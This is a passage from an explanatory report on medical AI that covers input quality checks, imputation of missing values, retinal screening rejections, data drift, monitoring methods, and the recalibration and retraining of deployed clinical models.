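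value used = last value × (1 − age in hours / 8)

A lactate of 6 from six hours ago therefore becomes 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, and the sepsis model would again return 14%. The formula lowers every result as it ages, which makes an old lactate look healthier and an old blood pH look dangerously acidic, even if the pH was normal when measured.

Once a result is too old, MedROAD V3 replaces it with the midpoint of the range its developers allow for that test. Whether this value is unremarkable, as Boulanger describes it, depends on the test. The range for sodium is 100 to 180 mmol/L, and its midpoint of 140 is normal. The range for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is 0 to 20 mg/dL, so a missing result becomes 10, which in a real patient would suggest severe kidney failure.

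These substitutions may do less harm than they appear to. The developers trained the model on data with gaps filled in the same way, and they gave it an extra input for each measurement that shows whether the value is missing. The model could therefore learn that a creatinine of 10 marked as missing does not mean kidney failure.

A missing result can help a prediction because the decision to order a test carries information. In Boulanger's tests, a model using 29 inputs that recorded only how staff had documented and managed each patient reached an AUC of 0.767, compared with 0.816 for the full system. Removing those inputs from the full system lowered its AUC by only 0.007, so it did not depend on them heavily.

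Clinicians may not learn that the software has filled in a missing value. MedROAD V3 computes an explanation of the inputs behind a score only when the score is high enough to trigger an alert. A patient who seems healthy because of a substituted value would get neither.

Software could instead calculate the score for several plausible lactate values. If 1.5 and 6 were equally likely, the scores would be 14% and 86%, averaging 50%. This average would be a fairer estimate than 14%, but shown alone, it would still look like an ordinary score.

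### Checks on values, units, times and devices

Input quality checks, which some engineers call signal qualification, run at several points between the measuring device and the model:

| Check | Where it runs | What usually follows a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Range, unit and timestamp | When a result arrives from a laboratory or monitor | Software converts the value or treats it as missing |
| Device metadata | When an image or recording arrives | Software withholds the score and a person reviews the case |
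| Signal quality index | After the recording, before the model runs | The device asks for a new recording or skips that stretch |
| Image gradability model | Straight after the photograph | The operator takes another photograph or refers the patient |

A range check compares each value with fixed limits. The limits have to allow values from very ill patients, so they also let through many errors. A lactate of 18 could be a true result in mmol/L from a patient in septic shock, or a normal result in mg/dL, equivalent to about 2 mmol/L. Only the unit sent with the result can distinguish the two. A unit check reads the unit, converts the value if necessary and rejects it if the unit is missing.

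Rejecting a value can make matters worse if the software then replaces it with another. If a range check discarded a true lactate of 20 and the software substituted 1.5, the sepsis probability would fall from above 99.99% to 14%.

MedROAD V3 instead replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit, so creatinine values of 20 and 30 become the same input. This made one input identical for every patient. The developers had calculated it from sodium, potassium and bicarbonate, using a formula that gives 3.6 for typical healthy values, but they had set its upper limit at 2. After a final scaling step, the input was always 1.0. A range check could not find the fault because 1.0 was within the allowed range. A check for inputs that never vary only logged a warning. Boulanger has since changed that check to stop training when it finds such an input.

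A timestamp check compares the time of a sample with the current time. It can reject results that are too old or dated in the future, but it accepts a wrong time that is plausible. Under MedROAD V3's rule, if the laboratory's clock were six hours slow, a fresh lactate of 6 would become 1.5. The system also checks for completeness and produces no score until it has received at least three different vital signs.

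Image files usually record the machine's manufacturer, model and software version. A device metadata check compares these with a list of equipment on which the developers have tested the AI. The list has to include software versions, because checking only the machine's model would have missed the upgrade in Scotland. Software can check patients' eligibility in a similar way. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* lists automated eligibility checks among the things its team assessed at the 12 London sites.

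These checks work only if the fields are correct. The manufacturer of the ECG machine in Hamada and colleagues' study does not allow its AI risk estimate to be used for people under 40. To include younger participants, the researchers entered their age as 40, and the machine returned a risk level. One participant, a 28-year-old woman, was rated low risk on one standard recording and high risk on another about 15 minutes later. The researchers entered the false ages openly, but a busy clinic could enter one just as easily.

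### Signal quality indices

A signal quality index is a number that describes how clean a stretch of recording is. *Explainable AI associates ECG aging effects with increased cardiovascular risk* describes a simple one for ECGs. The software uses a Fourier transform, which splits the recording into waves of different frequencies. It counts the power between 0.66 and 2.5 Hz, which corresponds to heart rates of 40 to 150 beats per minute, as signal and compares it with the power at the noise frequencies:

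signal-to-noise ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

If a recording's signal power is 80 and its noise power is 20, its signal-to-noise ratio is about 6 decibels. If the noise power rises to 80, the ratio falls to 0 decibels. Developers choose a minimum ratio, and the software rejects recordings below it.

An index like this can misclassify both noise and signs of illness. An arm that moves once a second adds power at 1 Hz, which is inside the range for heartbeats. A heart racing at 180 beats per minute has its main rhythm at 3 Hz, which is outside that range, so the software might reject the recording because the patient is ill. Swapping the arm cables turns the lead I trace upside down but doesn't change its index, because an inverted trace has the same power at every frequency.

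Developers often check the quality of an optical sensor's pulse waveform by comparing the shapes of the beats. The software cuts the recording into single beats, averages them into a template and calculates how closely each beat correlates with it. A steady pulse gives correlations close to 1, and movement lowers them. An irregular heart rhythm can lower them too, which is a problem for a device meant to detect irregular rhythms. An oximeter that reads too high can still produce an excellent waveform, so this check does not detect the bias.

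The length of the window used to measure noise also matters. *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization* points out that the usual windows of 1 to 10 seconds average out brief disturbances. Suppose the signal power is 20 throughout a ten-second window, and the noise power is 1 except for half a second, when it is 100. The average noise power is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, so the signal-to-noise ratio for the whole window is about 5 decibels. During that half-second, the ratio is −7 decibels, and the model could easily mistake the disturbance for an abnormal beat.

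The paper proposes a neural network that estimates the noise at every point instead. The network was 98% accurate on recordings from volunteers who performed set movements. Everyday movement is less predictable, so it could be less accurate in ordinary use.

When a hospital ECG fails a quality check, a nurse can usually repeat it within minutes. With a wearable device, there is often no one to repeat the recording, so the device skips it. This leaves gaps in the data whenever the wearer moves, and any model that uses the data has to handle missing values.

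### Retinal photographs and the Thai clinics

Retinal screening has some of the best evidence on what happens after software rejects an input. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if untreated. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Autonomous means that no doctor reviews the photographs before the patient gets a result, so the software itself has to reject blurred ones.

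Developers can train a gradability model on photographs that experts have labelled as either good enough or too poor to grade. The model returns a quality score, and photographs that score below a threshold do not get a diagnosis. But experts disagree about the labels. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the share of images that readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%.

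Some systems warn about poor photographs without rejecting them. The system evaluated in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, prompts the user to retake a poor photograph but still grades every image.

Google's system in Thailand rejected poor-quality images. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. A specialist's reading could take up to ten weeks, while the AI could in principle return a result in less than ten minutes.

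Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It referred these patients to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not take time off work or had no car. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye.

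The share of patients who had an image rejected was probably higher than the share of images rejected. If each patient had one photograph per eye and the system rejected exactly a fifth of the photographs, the share of patients with at least one rejection would be between 20%, if both of a patient's photographs always failed together, and 40%, if they never did.

The team then had eye specialists review rejected images together with the patient's medical records, instead of having the system refer all those patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary journey without lowering the quality threshold, but it required specialists' time, which the AI was supposed to save.

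Another remedy is to widen the pupils with eye drops. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, 31.0% of 700 patients had at least one eye that one of the two graders could not assess. With drops, this fell to 11.4%.

### Later results from retinal screening

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening retinopathy. It referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor vision and ungradable images, so it does not show how many were due to image quality. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure.

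Yuan and Lee (2022), commenting on the study in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, called several benefits of the AI "implied but unproven", including more objective decisions about which images are ungradable.

Other studies found very different rejection rates. The review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 3% to 24% of images. In one study it covers, the AI classified 36% of images as ungradable, while an ophthalmologist classified 16% as ungradable. The AI also led to 72% more referrals than manual diagnosis.

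Patients can also fail a check because photographs are missing. IDx-DR needs two images of each eye, which excludes people with only one eye. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports that missing images prevented IDx-DR from analysing 7.8% of patients, compared with 5.7% for RetCAD, which accepts a single image.

A deployment at a health centre in Punjab had the opposite problem: the AI accepted most of the unusable photographs. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, trained the optometrists for 15 days and set up a dark room so that patients' pupils would widen naturally. Human graders still found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, including 21 with cataracts, which cloud the lens. The AI graded 682 of the 686, including all 21 of the rejected eyes with cataracts, so its quality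 check caught only about 8% of the unusable photographs.

The study's main accuracy figure for this deployment, a sensitivity of 99.6% for any retinopathy, also seems wrong. The AI found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the human graders found it in 189, so the sensitivity cannot have been above 66%. The reported sensitivity and specificity (64.7%) are probably swapped. It is unclear how many of the missed cases, if any, were due to poor photographs.

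Published accuracy can look better than it should if researchers leave out the images a system rejects. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies left them out. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95% for patients it can grade, but rejects 20% of all patients. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The system grades 80 of these and detects the disease in 73. If all rejected patients see a specialist, 93 of the 100 get the care they need, but so many healthy patients are rejected that 216 of the 900 are also sent to a specialist, compared with 45 if the system could grade everyone. If the rejected patients never see a specialist, only 73 of the 100 get care.

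A referral often does not lead to an examination. In Punjab, the researchers reached 28 of 64 referred patients by telephone, and only nine had followed the advice. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Patients whose images are rejected also need an examination more than most, since *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a finding that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease.

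### Inputs that pass every check

The lactate of 6 from the patient who had just had a seizure would pass all the checks on blood results, because it was accurate, recent and in the correct unit. These checks do not test whether the developers had records of similar patients.

Sharp photographs can be unfamiliar in the same way. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a study in which 44.2% of people in a remote screening programme for diabetic retinopathy had some other eye disease. A model that only grades diabetic retinopathy cannot identify those diseases, even in a clear photograph. *Barriers and Enablers* also describes an AI trained on retinal images from a Chinese population. In Australia, its specificity was lower for Aboriginal patients than for others. Better focus or lighting would not correct errors caused by differences between populations.

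Finding such cases requires comparing the input with the development data, as OOD detectors are designed to do. But even a perfect comparison would not catch an oximeter reading of 92% when the true saturation is 88%. The reading is plausible, and it is also familiar because many patients in the development data really had a saturation of 92%. Only a second measurement by another method, such as a laboratory test of arterial blood, would reveal the error, and a doctor who sees 92% may have no reason to order one.

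## Change over time and the monitoring of deployed models

Drift is any shift in the data that develops over time at one site. A hospital may keep the same machines and the same model while its treatments, tests and record-keeping change. Errors can then build up over months even though every input passes its checks. A swapped cable or a blurred photograph, by contrast, spoils only one input, and repeating the recording or photograph corrects the error.

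### Causes of drift at one hospital

A new treatment can change what an input implies. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths on data from before vaccination. Once most patients had been vaccinated, the model would dangerously overestimate their risk of dying. A new laboratory assay can also change what a blood result implies, as with troponin.

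Changes in coding rules affect both inputs and outcomes. In October 2015, American hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10, and codes such as E11 replaced code 250 for diabetes. A model that looked for code 250 would have found no new diabetics from that month on. Staff can also start recording a condition more often without any change in the patients. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found that recorded delirium became more common at a German heart centre while the hospital worked extensively to recognise and treat it. They discarded the centre's data from before 2017 because staff had probably missed many cases until then.

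New record software can rename a field or delay results. If laboratory results reach the model two hours late, it will score many patients without them. Referral patterns can also change. When family doctors begin to treat milder cases themselves, the hospital's patients are sicker on average.

Sometimes the hospital changes how it uses the model. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. They tracked the number needed to screen, which is the number of flagged patients for each one who has the outcome. Its monthly median was 19 in the first year. In February 2021 it jumped to a median of 136 because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader group of patients, though it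 was still 22 in the original group. Someone who saw only the overall figure could have concluded that the model had broken.

### When treatment changes the outcome

A model that prompts effective treatment changes the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, correctly giving each a 40% risk of deteriorating without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early, which halves the risk, so 20 deteriorate instead of 40. The model now seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two, even though its scores were correct.

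Correcting this apparent error is dangerous. If the developers refit the model to the new outcomes, similar patients will score 20%, which is below the threshold, and will no longer trigger an alert. If doctors then no longer treat these patients early, 40 in 100 will deteriorate, as before.

The bias can also make the model look better than it is. An alert may prompt doctors to order the tests that establish a diagnosis, so flagged patients receive the diagnosis more often.

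Even without alerts, a change in outcomes can be ambiguous. Davis and colleagues also followed a hospital readmission model at Vanderbilt for just over four years, tracking the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions. The ratio varied without a trend for two and a half years and then may have begun to fall. A fall could mean that care had improved or that the model's calibration had worsened, and the ratio alone can't distinguish the two.

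### How much models deteriorate

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens if a hospital never updates its models. The researchers trained neural networks on a Boston hospital's intensive-care records for patients from 2008 to 2010. Four hours after admission, the networks predicted death, a long stay, sepsis or the need for a ventilator. The researchers then applied the networks to patients from later years, up to 2017–2019.

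Sepsis prediction deteriorated most, with a drop in AUC of up to 0.090. The researchers translated this into errors among 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, using an alert threshold of 10%:

| Training data | Test data | Missed sepsis cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

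Nearly a decade of change therefore led to one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 admissions. This loss matters, but it was more gradual than the one after the scanner upgrade in Scotland. Mortality and ventilator predictions worsened less than those for sepsis and length of stay. The study could not show how fast the models deteriorated, because the database gives dates only in three-year blocks.

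The researchers also tried several training methods designed to find patterns that stay the same from one period to the next. None was consistently better than ordinary training on the same data from 2008 to 2016.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They built models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury using about 370,000 stays at two German hospitals (a community hospital in Nürtingen and the heart centre). They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on each later year up to 2021. No AUC changed significantly between years. They also found no significant loss of clinical benefit using decision curve analysis, which weighs detected cases against false alarms.

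The alert rates at Nürtingen look less reassuring, because they rose from 11.9% of patients in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021 while the share of patients with sepsis barely changed (1.67% and 1.66%). Even if the model had alerted for every patient with sepsis, only 14% of alerts would have been correct in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The rise began before the pandemic and probably reflects longer patient records, which contained more data that could trigger an alert. However, records also grew longer at the heart centre, where the sepsis alert rate stayed at about 13%.

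The decision curve analysis could hardly have registered these extra alerts. It calculates

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

where t is the threshold. The hospital's sepsis threshold was 2.67%, so a false alarm counted for only 0.027 of a detected case. The 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients, if all were false, would cost as much as missing one or two cases. A nurse who answers the alerts might weigh them differently.

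The third study covers models that clinicians were actually using. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds:

| System | AUC before use, in months 0–5, and later | Calibration slope before use, in months 0–5, and later |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
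| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome after a CT or MRI scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first six months, the AUC of the first two systems barely changed, but their calibration slope fell well below the ideal value of 1. Their predictions had become too extreme, although the systems still ranked cases about as well as before. The scan-based system's AUC, however, fell clearly in the same period.

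Kopanitsa compared these trends with possible causes. In all four systems, calibration was worse when more inputs were missing at the moment of prediction. In the ward and sepsis systems, missing data increased most in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and record fields that stay empty until staff complete a step of their work. Changes in patient demographics were almost unrelated to calibration. The link with missing inputs is useful because a hospital can count them without waiting for outcomes. But the data covered at most 24 months for each system, and two quantities that change steadily over the same months will correlate even if neither causes the other.

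Staff responses to the models may also explain some of the decline. The ward and sepsis systems, which prompted staff to act on high scores, lost the most calibration. The other two, which produced no interruptive alerts, lost less. If staff prevented some of the predicted deteriorations, high scores would look too high, which would lower the slope. Kopanitsa acknowledges that using a model can change the outcomes it predicts, but the study did not measure how much of the decline this explains.

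### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs, its scores or its accuracy against outcomes. Inputs are available first. Software compares recent inputs with a reference set, such as the developers' validation data, to test whether both could plausibly come from the same distribution.

Analysts often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare old and new patients on a single measurement. It finds the value at which the shares of old and new patients below that value differ most. If 60% of the old lactates were below 2 and only 45% of the new ones are, the largest gap is at least 15 percentage points. The test calculates how often a gap that large would arise by chance, which is the p-value. With many measurements, some will differ by chance, so analysts often apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With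 34 measurements and a 5% error rate, each p-value has to be below about 0.15%.

Testing each measurement separately misses changes in how measurements combine. If fever and a fast heart rate used to occur together but now occur in different patients, each measurement can still have the same distribution as before.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole inputs instead. It needs a measure of similarity between two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. A usual choice is e^(−d²/2σ), where d is the distance between them and σ sets the scale. Then

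MMD² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

With two old lactate values of 1 and 2, two new ones of 4 and 5, and σ = 1, the similarity within each pair is 0.61 and the average similarity between the pairs is 0.04, so MMD² is about 1.13. If both sets came from the same distribution, MMD² would be zero on average. To judge whether a value is large, software pools the inputs, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of those splits give a value as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. For images, the software measures distances between the lists of features that a neural network extracts.

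These tests can flag harmless changes. With enough patients, even a slight increase in average age becomes statistically significant. The tests also miss any concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as when a new drug halves the risk of death for patients with the same measurements.

### Scores and alert rates

The model's scores are available just as quickly, and they reflect changes in the inputs that affect its predictions. Software can apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the scores or simply count alerts.

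*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a figure over time with limits for its normal variation. Suppose a breast screening programme screens 1,000 women a week and its AI recalls 5% of them. The weekly count would vary around 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so limits set at three standard deviations would be about 29 and 71. In the earlier invented example, an update that raised every score by 0.5 increased recalls among healthy women from 5% to 13%. A similar increase here would bring the count to about 130 in the first week, far above the upper limit.

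Limits this wide give a false alarm about once in 370 weeks. But a hospital that watches 30 such charts should expect one about every 12 weeks, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. Wider limits reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real changes, particularly small ones. A rise from 50 recalls to 55 could stay within the limits for years. Charts that add up small deviations from week to week are better at detecting such a rise.

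A normal alert rate does not show that the alerts are for the right patients. In the Boston study, the outdated sepsis model would have alerted for about 38 of 100 patients in 2017–2019, and the newer one, trained on data up to 2016, for about 37. But the newer model found eight of the 11 sepsis cases, and the outdated one found six. An abnormal rate does not prove an error either, because the condition may have become more common. Davis and colleagues point out that clinicians may notice a failing tool before monitoring detects the problem. During COVID-19, for example, nurses' complaints exposed the surge in sepsis alerts.

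### Waiting for outcomes

Only outcomes show whether the predictions were right, and they arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, staff usually knew within three days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but a confirmed outpatient diagnosis took two to eight weeks. Enough cases then have to accumulate before anyone can judge the model's performance.

Suppose a screening AI has a sensitivity of 90%, and a change in equipment lowers it to 80%. The number of cancers needed to detect the drop is approximately

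n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 85

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. At 1,000 screens a week and 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, the programme needs about 11 weeks of data. During that time the AI would miss about 17 cancers instead of 8 or 9.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes one planned test at the end. A programme that tested every week would need stricter limits to avoid false alarms. Detecting a drop to 85% would take about 316 cancers, or 40 weeks. If only a tenth of the women were screened on the affected machine, detecting even the drop to 80% there would take about two years. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to assess medical AI, warns that a stable average can hide this kind of drift in a subgroup.

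The programme also has to learn which women had cancer. It finds out about recalled women within weeks, but a cancer that everyone missed may go undetected until the next screen. A monitor that uses only cancers found at screening gives earlier results but leaves out some of the cancers that matter most for judging sensitivity.

Recorded outcomes can mislead even when they are complete. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found that calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for acute kidney injury. Removing kidney patients from the data, or lowering the share with the condition, did not produce a shift, so the smaller number of sepsis and delirium cases probably does not explain the difference. The researchers suspect the labels, because they identified kidney injury by applying fixed criteria to laboratory values but took sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, which depend on staff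 coding practices.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

Several methods try to avoid the wait for labels by estimating performance from unlabelled data. The simplest uses the model's own probabilities, assuming they are calibrated. Suppose a sepsis model gives 10 patients a score of 80%, 20 a score of 30% and 100 a score of 2%. These groups should then contain 8, 6 and 2 patients with sepsis. With an alert threshold of 50%, the model flags only the first group, so its estimated sensitivity is 50% (8 of 16 patients) and an estimated 80% of its alerts are correct.

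The estimate can be accurate when only the mix of patients changes and the scores remain calibrated for the new mix. But a hospital usually wants the estimate because it doubts the scores. On the low-prevalence ward described earlier, the sepsis model alerted for 50 of 1,000 patients, each with a score of at least 50%. This method would therefore estimate that at least 25 of the alerts were correct, but only 14 were.

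Another approach estimates a model's current accuracy by reweighting past patients with known outcomes to match the current mix of patients. If a model was right for 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, and older patients rise from a fifth to half of the total, its expected accuracy falls from 86% to 80%. This estimate requires accuracy within each group to stay the same and the old data to include every kind of new patient. The method therefore cannot account for patients with a disease that emerged after the developers collected the data.

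A different calculation estimates prevalence, on the assumption that the condition still looks the same. In the emergency department, the sepsis model alerted for 35% of patients with sepsis and 3.75% of those without it. If it now alerts for 5% of all patients, the prevalence p must satisfy

0.35 × p + 0.0375 × (1 − p) = 0.05

which gives p = 4%, the ward's true figure. But suppose alerts in the emergency department fell to 5% because a new analyser reads lactate too low. The same equation would still give 4%, although 20% of patients had sepsis. If the hospital then lowered every probability to match, the model would miss even more cases. All these methods depend on knowing what kind of shift has occurred, and the unlabelled data may not settle that.

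### Identifying the kind of shift

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three detectors in simulations with retinal photographs. One tested the model's outputs, one used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on image features, and one trained a second network to tell old images from new ones. Given enough images, the output test and the second network detected the simulated shifts, while MMD was less accurate.

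In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues found that the best detector depends on the type of shift. They used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and created shifts by changing disease prevalence, the share of women or the share of images from each scanner. The test on the model's outputs was best at detecting changes in prevalence. It detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women on chest X-rays, because these hardly affected the pneumonia scores. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of the scanner changes, while maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detected at least 80% with almost every feature extractor.

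How well shifts were detected also depended heavily on the network that supplied the features. A network trained to diagnose a disease can lose much of the information that would reveal a new scanner. Networks trained without labels keep more of it and detected subtle shifts better, even when trained only on everyday photographs. This may partly explain why MMD did worse in the earlier comparison.

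Roschewitz and colleagues then combined the tests to identify the cause:

1. Run the output test and MMD. If neither finds a difference, report no shift.
2. Otherwise, estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs, and resample the reference images to match it.
3. Run MMD again. If the difference has gone, report a prevalence shift.
4. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, report both kinds of shift. Otherwise, report a covariate shift alone.

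With 1,000 new images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. It correctly identified 89% of shifts involving only scanner changes with 500 images. The false alarm rate was mostly close to the intended 5%, so a hospital that ran the test weekly on separate batches could expect two or three false alarms a year.

The result affects what a hospital should do next, because correcting for prevalence after a scanner change can make calibration much worse. However, the procedure cannot distinguish a covariate shift caused by new machines from one caused by new patients. It also has no category for concept shift, so it would detect no shift if a treatment changed outcomes but not images. The researchers also knew which shifts they had created, whereas several things may change at once in a hospital.

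### From an alarm to a decision

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) tested detection and repair together on records of 143,049 general internal medicine patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its monitoring did not need outcomes, and it detected significant shifts linked to demographics, hospital type, admission source and important laboratory tests. The researchers then tried transfer learning, which adapts a model from one setting to another, and updating the model whenever the monitoring detected drift. Both strategies reduced the harm, and performance during the pandemic improved significantly. The repair still requires outcomes, because the model has to learn from cases with known outcomes.

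Updating a model creates a new risk, because the replacement may be worse. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from researchers in Sweden that tries to set explicit rules for deciding whether to update. The system adds each new batch of data to the training set, trains a candidate model and tests it on a fixed set of patients. It then approves the candidate, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. Separately, it raises an alarm if the model already in use seems to be at risk. The worst combination is a rejection with an alarm, because the current model may be unsafe and there is no acceptable replacement.

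The researchers tested AEGIS on public intensive-care data from 20,336 patients, using a simple sepsis model. They designed several batches to trigger particular decisions, so the correct decisions on those batches show only that the rules work as written. In one batch, they corrupted the labels and measurements of 25,000 training records. The candidate model's sensitivity fell to 43%, compared with 72% for the first model, and AEGIS rejected it. Its AUC was still 0.912, close to the first model's 0.922, so monitoring the AUC alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

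A second test used a real difference between two hospitals. AEGIS computes a drift score between 0 and 1 from Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on 34 measurements and treats 0.30 as the start of minor drift. The researchers drew 100 batches from each hospital at every batch size:

| Patients per batch | AUC for separating the hospitals | Second-hospital batches that reached 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% |
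| 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% |

No batch from the first hospital reached 0.30. In batches of 100 patients, the drift score already separated the hospitals perfectly, but it never crossed the threshold. An intensive-care unit that admits 20 patients a week would need about six months to collect 500. A lower threshold for small batches could give an earlier warning, but the researchers would have to check how many false alarms it caused.

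AEGIS also managed a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, with data from 2,601 people. As the training set grew from 1,350 to 2,150 scans, the model's overlap with experts' outlines (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.742 to 0.707 on the fixed test set but rose from 0.892 to 0.931 on the incoming batches. AEGIS rejected the later candidates because they did worse on the fixed set. That is the safe choice if the fixed set still resembles the hospital's patients. If practice has changed permanently, the rule could keep an outdated model in use because it performs well on old cases.

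Afdideh and colleagues present AEGIS as a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds. The sepsis model used measurements from the whole intensive-care stay, so it did not predict sepsis in advance, as a model in clinical use must. The drift score covers only changes in the inputs and assesses each measurement separately.

### Recalibration

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. Intercept recalibration adds a constant to every patient's log-odds:

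new log-odds = a + old log-odds

Analysts choose *a* so that the average predicted risk matches the observed rate. The prior-odds correction described earlier is a special case in which *a* is calculated from the change in prevalence.

If the predictions are also too extreme, a slope can pull them together:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

A b below 1 moves high and low risks closer to the middle. Applied to the invented sepsis model, the two methods might give these results:

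| Lactate | Original score | a = −0.5 | a = −0.5, b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 13% | 19% |
| 4 | 55% | 43% | 41% |
| 6 | 86% | 79% | 68% |

Fitting a and b to known outcomes is also called Platt scaling. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used it to correct an error that their training method had made likely. Patients without the condition far outnumbered those with it, which can bias training. The researchers had therefore removed many patients without the condition from the training data, leaving five for every patient with it. At Nürtingen, about 1.5% of patients had sepsis, or roughly one for every 66 without it. A model that learned the training odds would overstate the real odds about 13-fold. The uncorrected models did overestimate risk, and Platt scaling brought the predictions much closer to the observed rates.

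Threshold recalibration changes only the score at which the system alerts. For the sepsis model, raising the threshold from 50% to 62% produces the same alerts as subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds, but it leaves the displayed probabilities wrong, which matters if doctors read them. A hospital can set a new threshold from the alert rate before outcomes are known, as Kelly and colleagues did in London.

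Small hospitals may have too few outcomes to use these methods. With 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition, the estimate of a has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, so a corrected score of 50% could correspond to a true risk anywhere from 45% to 55%. With 100 patients and 10 cases, the range is about 34% to 66%, and the correction could easily make the scores less accurate. Davis and colleagues suggest that such hospitals could pool their data to monitor and update models.

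### When a model needs retraining

If b is positive, all of these adjustments keep patients in the same order, so they cannot correct a wrong ranking. For example, the sepsis model would need another input to separate a patient with sepsis from one who has the same lactate after a seizure. A fall in AUC is therefore a reason to consider retraining, as is an input that has disappeared or changed meaning. If a software update has only renamed a field, engineers should repair the connection before anyone changes the model.

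Retraining needs more data than recalibration. Older records add cases but describe older practice. In Boston, extending the training data from 2008–2010 to include the years up to 2016 reduced both missed cases and false alarms. A model trained on 2017–2019 alone raised even fewer false alarms but missed one more case. If clinicians have been acting on the model's alerts, the newest records also include the outcomes of patients treated partly because of those alerts, and the retrained model could wrongly learn that such patients are not at high risk.

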